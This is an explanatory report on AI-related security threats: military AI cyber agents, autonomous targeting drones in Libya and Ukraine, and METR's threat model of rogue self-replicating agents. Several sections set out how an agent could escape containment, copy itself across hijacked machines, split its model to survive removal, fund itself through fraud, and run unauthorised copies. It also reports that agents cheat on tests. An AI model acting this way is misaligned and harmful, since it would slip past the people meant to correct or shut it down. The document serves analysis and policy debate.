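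Dubber and Lazar give two reasons why a state would want such an agent. The first is coercion. A government that can credibly threaten another country's electricity, fuel and water has a strong bargaining position, so Dubber and Lazar expect military agents to specialise in attacking those services. Criminals have less reason to specialise in this way, since they profit from a blackout only if somebody pays to end it.

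The second is a "cyber dead hand". In nuclear strategy, a dead hand is a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy has destroyed the government that built it. An agent could retaliate the same way against an attacker's infrastructure, and small countries without nuclear weapons could afford one.

It is less clear that this would work. A dead hand deters only an enemy who knows about it, and a state that revealed how it could get into a power grid would help the enemy keep it out. An agent that finds new flaws suits this purpose better than a store of secret exploits, which might stop working one by one. But the agent would have to wait for years without supervision and then judge correctly that its government had fallen. Dubber and Lazar suggest the agent could also act if its country were cut off from the internet, but a damaged undersea cable might look much the same to the agent.

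They also expect competition to push states into using these agents before anyone has tested them properly.

### How one could get loose

A MAICA might escape from the laboratory during testing, or spread beyond its intended target after launch, as NotPetya did. Somebody might steal and publish it. A government might also give it to a proxy, such as a militia or a criminal gang, to be able to deny responsibility for an attack. Dubber and Lazar think proxies would be less disciplined and have weaker technical oversight, so they could easily misuse the agent or let it spread by accident.

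An enemy could also try to turn the agent against its owner. In August 2026, a US military cyber official quoted by DefenseScoop warned of this risk with defensive agents: "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed."

Dubber and Lazar think a loose military AI cyber agent (MAICA) would be much harder to stop than a malfunctioning drone, which eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition. The agent could copy itself to machines in many countries, so seizing one machine would achieve little. It could also split its model into pieces on different machines and keep spare copies of each piece.

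In a hypothetical example, an agent splits its model among 15 hijacked machines, each of which is offline 5 percent of the time. All 15 are online together only 46 percent of the time (0.95^15). If the agent uses 30 machines and keeps each piece on two of them, both copies of a piece are offline only 0.25 percent of the time, and the whole model is available 96 percent of the time (0.9975^15).

Removing every copy would be difficult too. If there were 1,000 complete copies and defenders had a 99 percent chance of finding each one, an average of ten would survive, and defenders would have roughly a 1 in 23,000 chance of finding them all. Dubber and Lazar conclude that defenders might never be certain they had finished, but certainty may be the wrong standard. Ten surviving copies are a serious problem if they can spread again, but a much smaller one if the owners of the remaining machines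 have fixed the flaws the agent relied on.

Dubber and Lazar accept that a model spread across computers with slow connections would perform badly, but they call this an engineering problem that a well-funded state could solve within a few years. Anthropic's television boxes were slow, which suggests that much of the problem remains unsolved.

Dubber and Lazar argue that defenders might not notice such large files moving around, since thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large organisations without anyone noticing in time, as in the 2024 breach of the American telecommunications company AT&T. They add that a careful agent would install its full model only on powerful, neglected machines, though their answer is more convincing for a handful of copies than for thousands.

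Another objection is that autonomous agents are too fragile to work without people. Dubber and Lazar answer that computer networks follow written standards, which makes them easier for software to interpret than a battlefield, and that WannaCry and NotPetya did enormous damage without adapting. But those worms only had to spread and encrypt. Although they are good evidence that a crude program can hurt bystanders, they are weak evidence that a complicated one would carry out its instructions reliably.

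### What the US Army has asked for

In October 2026, *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) revealed documents about a US Army programme that closely resembles a MAICA. Army Cyber Command, which runs the Army's hacking operations, calls it ECHOTRIBBLE. A document for potential contractors describes it as "primarily focused" on offensive missions. The agents are meant to find their way through an enemy's networks and "neutralize" targets, which can mean disabling them temporarily or permanently, or deleting them.

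Much of this is also in public records, which Stanciuc examined in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (2026). According to the project page of the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, a non-profit that runs the programme with the Army, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". Slides from a June meeting with companies show the software arriving on a laptop, finding other devices on the network and making copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC.

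The agents should also contact the Army as little as possible and destroy themselves when they finish, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). Operators would set triggers in advance to determine what the agents attack and where.

Companies submitted 65 proposals, and the organisers chose one on 8 October without naming the company. According to the slides, a prototype was due about 23 November, roughly six months after the planned start of work. That date looks optimistic because there was still no contract in October. No working version is publicly known.

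The requirements may also conflict. The Army wants software that can run on an iPad, plan its own route, and work on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet. An agent on such a network can't use a large model hosted elsewhere, so it has to include its own or find a powerful machine nearby to run one. Anthropic's tests suggest that models small enough for cheap devices can't yet do the whole job. The first version of ECHOTRIBBLE may therefore rely more on ordinary programming and preset rules than the documents suggest.

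Experts were mostly worried about what the agents would damage on the way to their targets. Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security firm Abundant, asked whether an agent might go through an American water utility because an enemy was using the utility's computers, "and take that down too?" William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, said that armies trust young soldiers with loaded weapons partly because they know enough about the world to recognise a bad idea. He thinks public AI models lack this knowledge, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*.

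ECHOTRIBBLE is one of several American projects. Twenty, a startup founded by former military hackers and security specialists, signed contracts in the summer of 2025 worth up to $12.6 million to help US forces automate break-ins, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Hackers Go on Offense With Help From Cyber Startup* (2025). Its chief executive says the company exists "to industrialize cyber warfare", and investors valued it at $1 billion in June 2026, according to Axios' *Cyber warfare startup Twenty is now worth $1 billion* (2026). The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* reports that the NSA and US Cyber Command, which conducts cyber operations for the whole military, set up a joint task force in 2026 to put leading companies' models on their most secret networks. If that involves storing the models' weights on government machines, the NSA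 will have to guard something more valuable than EternalBlue, the hacking tool it lost.

Much less is public about other countries. Chinese and North Korean state groups use ARTEX, but anyone could download it, so their use of it reveals little about what their governments are building in secret. The United States may seem further ahead than it is because its Army advertises for contractors.

### The limits that American commanders describe

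The clearest public limit on these agents is human approval. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, said in April 2026 that the command "would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool", according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said in October that "all work right now" had a human in the loop, meaning people supervise and check what the agents do.

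Army Cyber Command began building a workforce of AI agents in April to run, defend and attack networks (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026). Staff give each agent the same role as a human specialist, check its work daily and retrain it when necessary. A governance board decides which tasks it may do unsupervised (Ceder, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, 2026). Eubank, who leads the command, said in August that no agent could yet accept risk on its own behalf (DefenseScoop, *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*).

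The Army expects to relax these limits. According to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, Eubank has asked how the command can "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". He says that no agent has strayed so far, and that one finished in two days what took an analyst six months. If people check every step of such work, the Army loses much of the speed it wants, so there will be constant pressure to check less.

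These assurances are hard to reconcile with a tool that must work with minimal oversight and seldom report back, unless a human in the loop means someone who chooses the target, sets the triggers and starts the agent. That definition would still allow an agent that nobody could supervise during the attack. Army Cyber Command didn't answer Biddle's questions about how it would prevent unintended damage.

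Novotny said that existing military rules, rather than new ones for AI, protect hospitals and schools from such attacks. Those rules prohibit commanders from attacking certain targets, but they don't ensure that an agent can recognise a hospital's server. Cyber Command plans to test whether its models follow instructions.

AI companies can't impose many limits of their own on an army. Cyber Command is building its systems so that it can swap one company's model for another's, and Novotny would accept an open-weight model from China if his operators wanted one. A company that objected to an operation might lose the contract without preventing the attack.

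None of the limits Novotny and Eubank described is a treaty, and Dubber and Lazar doubt that a ban would work. An inspector can't easily verify what cyber weapons a state has, because showing an exploit to outsiders makes it useless. Dubber and Lazar note that nuclear powers have publicly favoured keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. That promise is much easier to make, because a government gives up little by making it and gains protection from its own machines.

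### A leaked agent compared with a leaked exploit

EternalBlue began to lose its effectiveness when Microsoft released the patch, even though many users were slow to install it. No single patch could disable an agent that looks for new flaws or, like the Toronto worm, exploits newly published ones. A stolen harness could even become more dangerous over time, because its new owner could connect it to better models as they came out.

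However, a leaked agent's size would give it fewer potential users and hosts than EternalBlue had, at least until small models improve. WannaCry's main file was 3.64 megabytes and ran on almost any unpatched Windows computer. The largest model that copied itself in Palisade's tests takes up 119 gigabytes, about 33,000 times as much, and needs expensive processors.

Dubber and Lazar warn that somebody could rebuild a leaked MAICA from its weights alone. The Toronto and Taiwan cases suggest that the harness deserves at least as much attention as the weights. A thief who took only a military harness could connect it to an open-weight model and still have much of what the state paid for.

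The table sets the main steps of Dubber and Lazar's argument against the public evidence.

| Step in the argument | Public evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A military wants autonomous attack agents | Strong, from the Army's own records |
| Agents can carry out most of an intrusion | Strong, from the 2025 Claude Code campaign and Taiwan |
| An agent can escape from a test environment | Strong, from the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face |
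| An attack harness spreads after release | Strong for ARTEX, which a private developer published |
| An agent copies itself from machine to machine | Laboratory tests only |
| A model runs in pieces on scattered devices | Laboratory tests only, and very slowly |
| A state hands an agent to a proxy | No confirmed case, though a contractor may have run the Taiwan campaign |
| A state builds a cyber dead hand | Conjecture |
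| A loose agent repairs its network faster than defenders can clean it | Conjecture |

The early parts of the argument have held up well since 2025. The catastrophic part depends mostly on the claim in the last row, which nobody has tested outside a small simulated network with no defenders.

### Keeping military agents from spreading

To stop these agents from proliferating, Dubber and Lazar recommend that states not steal and publish each other's offensive tools, and not give capable agents to proxies even when they want deniability. They also recommend that researchers who build autonomous attack systems weigh the risks before releasing weights or code, and sometimes share them only with people they trust.

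The advice about proxies seems the most useful, because a government can follow it alone and has a selfish reason to, since a gang that receives an agent could later use it against the government that supplied it. The advice about stolen tools is sensible, but a state willing to publish a rival's tools to embarrass it is unlikely to follow that advice. Restricting research helps only if everyone who can build a good harness cooperates, and ARTEX's developer published one for anyone to download.

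In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) are more pessimistic about denying access to dangerous AI in general. Writing from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, they argue that this "seems impossible at the moment", partly because no country controls what other countries release.

For this reason Dubber and Lazar also want defences that assume some agents will get out. They recommend dividing the networks that run water and power into separate segments, so that an intruder in one can't reach the others, and keeping manual controls that work when the computers fail. They also suggest decoys that lure an agent into an isolated system where defenders can study it.

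Their recommendations against proliferation don't cover what an agency should do after losing an agent, although the NSA's apparent warning to Microsoft probably prevented a good deal of damage in 2017. Microsoft could fix the flaw behind EternalBlue by itself, but a lost AI agent might use flaws in many companies' products, including some that nobody had found yet. The agency could still tell those companies about every flaw the agent had used in testing, and tell network owners how to recognise the agent's activity. The warning would have to be public and fast to be useful, and a secretive agency would find both difficult.

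## Armed drones that pick their own targets

Libya's civil war produced the first widely reported case of a drone that may have chosen human targets by itself. In March 2021, a panel of experts told the UN Security Council (2021) that forces fighting for the government in Tripoli had used the Kargu-2 against commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that explodes close to its target. Like a military cyber agent, it is a hostile AI system, but someone has to build and deliver every copy.

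### What the UN panel established

The panel wrote that these drones could attack without a data link to an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability. It also listed Turkey's delivery of the Kargu-2 as a violation of the UN arms embargo on Libya. Neither finding proves that a drone killed anyone autonomously. The panel's account of the fighting gives no date, place or victim for a Kargu-2 attack, and Haftar's troops were also under fire from howitzers, rocket launchers and larger, remotely piloted drones.

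Experts read the passage differently, according to Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Kallenborn, the terrorism researcher, thought it "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that the Kargu-2 could work that way, but nobody knew whether it had.

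The head of STM, which makes the Kargu-2, denied it, saying that a person presses a button to attack and can cancel until the last moment, according to The EurAsian Times. But STM had advertised that the drone's software could engage vehicles and people. A manufacturer hoping for exports has reasons both to boast and to reassure, so neither statement is good evidence of what happened in Libya.

Kallenborn added that a Kargu-2 attacking by itself looks exactly like one with a pilot. Investigators have had the same problem in Ukraine.

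### What drones in Ukraine do without a pilot

Russia and Ukraine jam each other's radio signals so heavily that many drones lose contact with their pilots before reaching a target. Both armies have responded by automating some of the pilot's work on board the drone.

| Task the drone does itself | What people still decide | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating without satellite signals | The route and the target | Strong, for both armies |
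| Flying the final approach | The target | Strong, for both armies |
| Choosing the target | The area and the kind of object to attack | Good for a few Russian drones, unconfirmed for a Ukrainian test |

A drone's software navigates by comparing the roads, rivers and other landmarks in its camera footage with stored satellite pictures, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026).

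An operator usually marks a target, and the software steers the drone into it on the final approach, even if jamming cuts the connection. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a drone that can steer itself for the last 500 metres, and dozens of Ukrainian units use it, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since January.

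The price helps explain this growth. The Fourth Law sells its guidance unit for $150 and up, and says the unit adds 10 to 20 percent to the cost of a drone while making hits two to five times as likely. If that is right, each hit costs 40 to 78 percent less than it would without the unit.

With this kind of guidance, a drone is still close to a directed tool, because a person picks what it will hit. A drone that picks its own targets is a launched agent, though it runs for minutes or hours rather than weeks. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones in the war still generally needed an operator to identify targets. The evidence that some drones do not need one has since become much stronger.

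### Drones that chose, or may have chosen

The best-documented case is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which the New York Times investigated. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that operators launched about six drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Investigators recovered small Nvidia computers from two of them and could read the unencrypted contents. The software on one drone had probably picked out the station's propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. That drone missed and hit the wall of an apartment building, killing a 19-year-old student and two men sheltering nearby.

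Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists, who are on one side of the war, but missing antennas and readable code are much firmer evidence than anyone had in Libya. The deaths came from a miss, so they are better evidence of the drone's aim than of its ability to tell a gas tank from a person. That ability also seems poor. The military analyst Rob Lee said in December that automatic target recognition in Russian drones still makes many errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026).

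The V2U, an earlier Russian drone, is a less certain case. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* judges it "likely" to be fully autonomous, because the V2Us that Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no way to communicate with an operator. CSIS describes an attack in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route, circled above a group of vehicles and civilians, and then struck. However, V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 still contained mobile-phone modems, so a person may have redirected the group in May.

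Ukraine may have been the first country to use armed drones that pick their own targets. A Ukrainian drone maker told New Scientist that in 2024 ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they met, and that they killed two Russian soldiers. This account rests on the word of a company that sells such drones. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes the attack as a one-off test.

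Many more drones could choose their own targets but may not be allowed to. Ukraine fired more than 10,000 Hornet drones into Russia in three months of 2026, and most used AI for guidance and targeting, a defence source told Janes (2026). The Hornet can find and attack a target by itself, but the source didn't say how often a person had picked the target first. The Kyiv Independent sees no chance that Ukraine will soon let its long-range drones select their own targets. Another Ukrainian guidance system draws a rectangle around each possible target and waits for the operator to confirm the attack, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*.

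A Ukrainian air force officer said that Russia's Geran-4 attack drones can recognise and follow targets, but that it is hard to judge how much Russia relies on this ability, according to Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*.

### How such drones could reach armed groups

National armies launched all of these drones in Ukraine. Before the UN talks of November 2026, the UN human rights office warned that autonomous weapons aimed at people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibited them (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). This forecast could come true in several ways.

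Governments arm their allies. In Libya, Turkey supplied the government's side, while the United Arab Emirates supplied Haftar's forces, which the UN panel describes as armed groups. The suppliers couldn't be sure who would end up with the weapons. In May 2020, government forces captured a Russian-made air-defence system, and an armed group took it to the town of Zuwarah. After negotiations with the group, the system was moved to an airport in Tripoli, where Turkish forces guarded it to prevent accidental use. A drone that one person can carry would be much easier to keep and hide than that system, which filled a truck.

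A group can also build its own drones from things anyone can buy. Volunteers and engineers began building Russia's Molniya in garages, without a formal defence contract. They used foam, plywood and ordinary electronics, and spent about $300 on each drone. The Russian state later paid for mass production, and in September 2025 Russian forces launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model. Every mass-produced version has simple software for the final approach. The volunteers had advantages that most armed groups lack, including a nearby front line where soldiers could test each version and report back.

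Guidance software moves between owners even more easily. CSIS traced "Ira", a Russian drone operator's name for an AI feature, to a program the same manufacturer sells to civilian customers for monitoring energy infrastructure and spotting fires. Ukrainian companies develop such software separately from the aircraft so that it works on many kinds of drone, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

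Returning fighters could take their drone skills to gangs or militias. One Russian volunteer network, Project Archangel, has opened training centres in about 20 cities and taught thousands of soldiers, reservists and civilians to use drones. Some of them will eventually leave the war, but we don't know whether any will work for such groups. Self-guiding drones make this route less important because they take less skill to use.

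Most armed groups may not want a drone that chooses its own victims. A group that wants to kill a particular official or hit a particular barracks would do better with a human pilot, and many groups face opponents who rarely jam the pilot's signal. Such drones would appeal more to a group that faces a well-equipped army, or to the rare attackers who want to kill as many people as possible and don't care who they are.

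### Factories, ports and borders

Armed drones have to be manufactured one by one, while a software agent can copy itself. Ukraine launched 10,000 Hornets in three months, about 110 a day, and each one destroyed itself when it struck. If the factory had closed, the attacks would have ended when the stock ran out. Likewise, a militia that captures ten of these drones can make only ten attacks with them.

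This gives governments more places to intervene: the chip distributor, the factory, the port and the border. These interventions can fail, as they did in Libya, where the UN panel called the arms embargo "totally ineffective". Ships bound for Libya switched off their tracking signals and declared false destinations, and their crews stacked containers around the deck to hide the unloading. In June 2020, Turkish frigates three times stopped a European naval mission from inspecting the same cargo ship.

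Some interventions worked. Malta seized 141 vehicles meant for Haftar's forces, and Jordan halted an auction of military helicopters after learning that a private military company planned to use them in Libya. Inspectors can seize physical goods, but that power is of little use when a powerful navy is escorting the ship.

The software has no such weakness. Ukrainian specialists could read the code in the Zaporizhzhia drones, so anyone else who found the wreckage could presumably have copied it. A copy is harmless without an aircraft and explosives, but a group that already flies armed drones has both.

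### Export controls on chips and software

The main international agreements on weapons exports were designed for larger weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which 35 governments follow, places its strictest controls on systems that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. The V2U carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms, and its electric version flies 40 to 60 kilometres. The Wassenaar Arrangement, with 42 member states, covers conventional arms and some civilian technology with military uses. Neither agreement covers guidance software for small drones or the chips that run it.

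Western sanctions on Russia go further, but parts still get through. CSIS examined 705 AI-related components from Russian drones, including processors, memory and sensors, and found that more than half came from companies headquartered in the United States. American companies made 57 percent of the processors. Nvidia says it doesn't sell the computer used in the Zaporizhzhia drones in Russia, but resellers do, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). Elsewhere the computer sells from $249, usually to students and startups.

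These figures show that some parts get past the controls, but not how many the controls stop, because nobody can count the parts that never arrived. Sanctions probably make chips more expensive and deliveries less reliable, which matters to an army that needs thousands a month. They would make little difference to a small group that wanted ten and could buy them from an ordinary shop.

The AI companies' own rules matter even less here, because these drones don't need a large language model. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons, but a drone needs only a program that recognises one kind of object, which fits on a cheap computer. The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that his guidance software is very different from the AI in data centres that runs Claude.

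### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for 12 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 1980 treaty has 128 member states and already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The Japan Times (2021) reported that the United States, Japan and other countries prevented any move towards binding rules at the December 2021 review conference.

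The talks had made some progress by the next review conference. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of a draft text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. A year later, a group of government experts agreed on a text describing these weapons and the limits that should apply to them. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN resolution that called for negotiations.

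The review conference met from 16 to 20 November 2026 and ran into the early hours of 21 November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an international instrument instead.

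The experts now have two years to write it and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC's judgement seems more accurate, because the states that opposed a treaty in November can still block one in 2028, and the armies in Ukraine adopted AI guidance on a large scale in less time than the experts have.

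### Whether a ban would help

The ICRC wants new rules partly because people who launch autonomous weapons can't properly judge whether civilians will die. They choose a general description of a target, but not the particular target or the exact time and place of the attack. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects, and all those designed or used to attack people. It would allow others under limits, for example only against military objects and only where there are no civilians. The Zaporizhzhia attack, on a petrol station in an inhabited city, would have broken those limits.

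States that oppose a treaty generally argue that the existing laws of war are enough. The law professor Hitoshi Nasu defends that position in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021). It is already illegal to use a weapon that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, and commanders are responsible for whatever they launch. They can keep a drone within the law by sending it only where they expect no civilians. Nasu also asks why a drone that picks out soldiers should be less humane than artillery that hits everyone in an area. Some supporters of autonomous weapons argue that a machine could follow the rules better than frightened or angry soldiers do.

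The comparison with artillery is fair, but it depends on drones recognising soldiers reliably, which the drones of 2026 don't seem to do. Nasu himself doubts that a camera can recognise when a man is unconscious or trying to surrender. Existing law also didn't prevent the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, though neither would a treaty that Russia refused to join.

Enforcement may be the hardest problem. A drone that waits for a person to choose its target and one that chooses its own can have the same hardware and differ only in software. An inspector might have to wait for an attack and then search the wreckage for the code, which an army that expected an inspection could encrypt.

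Armed groups don't sign treaties, so a ban would affect them only indirectly. If fewer countries made and exported drones built to hunt people, fewer of them would reach militias through allies, capture or theft. But most proposed bans would still permit drones that fly only the final approach by themselves, and anyone with such a drone and the right software could convert it into a banned one.

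## METR's estimate of how far self-running AI agents could multiply

An AI agent that earns its own money could keep renting processors for new copies of itself as long as the copies earned more than they cost. The fullest attempt to estimate how far such agents could multiply is *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. It was published in November 2024 by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

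A threat model is an account of how something very bad might happen. METR's head, Beth Barnes, explained in AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024) that METR starts with a threat model, works out what an AI model would have to do in that scenario, and turns those activities into experiments.

METR's scenario has five stages. A model gets out of its developer's control because the developer publishes the weights, somebody steals them, or the model copies itself out. Agents running the model then earn money or steal processors, use these to run more copies, evade attempts to shut them down, and finally do serious harm. METR called such agents "rogue", but an agent that a criminal launched and can no longer stop would fit the scenario as well as one that turned on its makers.

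METR found no decisive barrier to growth unless governments intervened early. An agent would find it hard to buy processors openly because it isn't a legal person, but METR thought shell companies could get past basic identity checks. Agents could also buy graphics cards sold to gamers, which METR estimated provide about 10 percent of the world's computing power for running AI models. After talking to specialists, METR concluded that the authorities would struggle to shut down most of a network of small, hidden data centres.

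### From stolen money to human-equivalents

METR's estimate of rogue agents' income starts with business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a boss or supplier to trick a company into sending them money. METR estimated that the agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took 5 percent of that market, which implies a market of at least $4 billion a year.

One way to measure the population of AI agents is in human-equivalents, the number of full-time workers who could do the same amount of work. The reconstruction below starts from the low end of METR's income estimate and uses round numbers and 2026 prices, so it won't match METR's figures exactly.

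Suppose the agents earn $200 million a year and spend all of it on renting GPUs. Air and colleagues put the price of a GPU that can run a small but capable model at up to $2 an hour. At $2 an hour, one GPU costs $17,520 a year, so the agents can rent about 11,400. If each GPU runs one agent day and night, each agent works 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 2,000 for a full-time employee. If an agent also gets as much done in an hour as a person does, the whole population does the work of about 50,000 people.

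| Assumption | GPUs | Human-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 11,400 | 50,000 |
| Agents take 0.5% of the fraud market instead of 5% | 1,140 | 5,000 |
| Each GPU runs ten agents at once | 11,400 | 500,000 |

The second row may be more realistic than the first, because human fraudsters can use the same models and would compete for the same victims. The third row is also plausible, since one GPU can process several agents' requests at once. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

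How fast the population grows depends partly on what its backer wants. Suppose each agent needs one GPU, which costs $2 an hour or about $1,460 a month, and earns $2,190 a month. If the agents spend all their income on GPUs to run themselves and new copies, their number grows by half each month, and ten agents become 11,400 in about a year and a half. If the backer takes a third of the income, the remaining $1,460 covers only the existing GPU, and the population doesn't grow. A thief who wants to be paid therefore slows the population's growth, but a backer who wants destruction has no reason to take a share.

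### What a human backer can supply

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks that test whether AI agents can obtain resources, take model weights, copy a model onto new machines and keep it running there. The five models they tested did well on many tasks and could rent servers from cloud companies. But the models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that these models posed no credible threat of self-replication, but that models were improving quickly.

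A person with a passport can pass an identity check in minutes. Backers could help in similar ways throughout METR's story.

| Stage | Difficulty for an agent alone | What a backer can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Getting out | A closed model's weights are well guarded | A download of open weights, or an insider's help |
| Getting money and processors | It starts with nothing and has no bank account | Starting money and a way to pay |
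| Growing | Sellers want a name and a signed contract | Identity papers, accounts and a registered company |
| Evading shutdown | Hosting companies can switch it off | Private premises, or the protection of a government |
| Doing harm | It can't handle physical objects | Someone to collect, carry or build things |

A company can sign for the agents and also gives them legal cover. Its purchases look like those of any other AI startup, and it can complain if a supplier cuts it off. A state can offer more protection because it can refuse to help foreign police.

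Backers also make the agents easier to stop. Investigators can trace a passport, a lease or a bank account to a person, and a court can order that person to switch the machines off. If the agents have no backer, there is no such person to order. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that once a population of copies has escaped control, no single party has the authority to shut it down everywhere. Copies could keep running after an organisation believes it has switched them off, and other people could still trace their actions to the organisation.

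### Why METR gave the threat lower priority

METR was fairly confident that a population of rogue AI agents could grow and survive, but unsure how much it would add to the danger from AI. It therefore gave this threat lower priority than other threats.

There are good reasons for that doubt. Criminals and spies can do most of the same harm with agents they still control. The population would also have much less computing power than lawful users of AI. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated that the world had AI chips equivalent to about ten million of Nvidia's H100 GPUs in March 2025. Even if all 11,400 rented GPUs were H100s, they would be about 0.1 percent of that total. Being so few would help the agents hide, but it would not help them overpower defenders, who could use far more GPUs.

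By 2026, METR was studying agents inside AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses whether these agents could start "rogue deployments", in which an agent runs copies of itself on the company's machines without permission. Such an agent would already have access to a leading model and many processors, so it could skip the hardest parts of the 2024 scenario. An agent might start a rogue deployment because training rewards models for solving problems by any available means. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests.

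METR (2026) also found that these agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do. An agent needs all three to hide from the police for months, so the finding supports the lower ranking for now. The finding is less reassuring if a person does the planning and leaves the engineering to the agents.

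### How replication lost its place in company rules

AI companies once took replication seriously. According to Pan and colleagues, OpenAI tested for it under the name "model autonomy" and Google DeepMind under "self-proliferation", while Anthropic drew on METR's earlier work on "autonomous replication and adaptation".

OpenAI moved replication to a research category in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards. According to the blog Live in the Future, Anthropic dropped replication from version 3.0 of its equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, three months before Palisade published Claude's 81 percent success rate.

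The argument for the change is similar to METR's. Replication alone harms nobody, and the companies can watch for the abilities that would make it dangerous, such as hacking. OpenAI still has thresholds for hacking. But a test of hacking alone would have missed most of the progress that Palisade measured, which was in installing the model. Keeping the replication threshold would have taken little effort, and outsiders would have learned when the leading models crossed it.

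### A forecast of 100,000 agents

Ånestrand (2025), in *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, gave dates for when a rogue population might appear, which METR did not. The timeline is a variation on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by the AI Futures Project about how AI might develop. Ånestrand assumes that a model able to replicate without human control exists by early 2026, and that an open-weight model with the same ability comes out about six months later. In the timeline, people then release agents, some carelessly and some on purpose, and about 100,000 are running by November 2026.

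| Aim | Share | Agents | Who starts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning money | 70% | 70,000 | People and companies who want the profits |
| Cyberwarfare | 20% | 20,000 | Mostly states |
| Miscellaneous | 7% | 7,000 | People with all sorts of aims, from helping others to spreading a message |
| Destruction | 3% | 3,000 | The curious and the malicious |

Human backers largely explain these proportions. Agents that seek money multiply fastest because they pursue nothing else and because their backers give them starting funds, as states also do for their agents. Ånestrand counts agents as rogue even if they still follow their backers' instructions, as long as nobody can control them. The share of destructive agents stays low because governments hunt those first. It never reaches zero because agents with other aims sometimes turn destructive after users get around their safeguards or the agents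 retrain themselves.

Ånestrand expected about a million agents by April 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027. In a comment under the LessWrong copy of the timeline, Ånestrand put the maximum at a few million, because the models would be too large for the available hardware to run more.

### What had happened by December 2026

The forecast predicted models' abilities well. By February 2026, a leading model could break into a weakly protected machine and install a working model there, and by May, open-weight models had copied themselves across several machines in a laboratory.

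It appears to have been wrong about the population. By early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a self-sustaining group of agents outside a test. The criminal agents that stole keys to pay for their own reasoning came closest, but their operators still controlled them, and the agents added keys to a pool rather than setting up copies of themselves.

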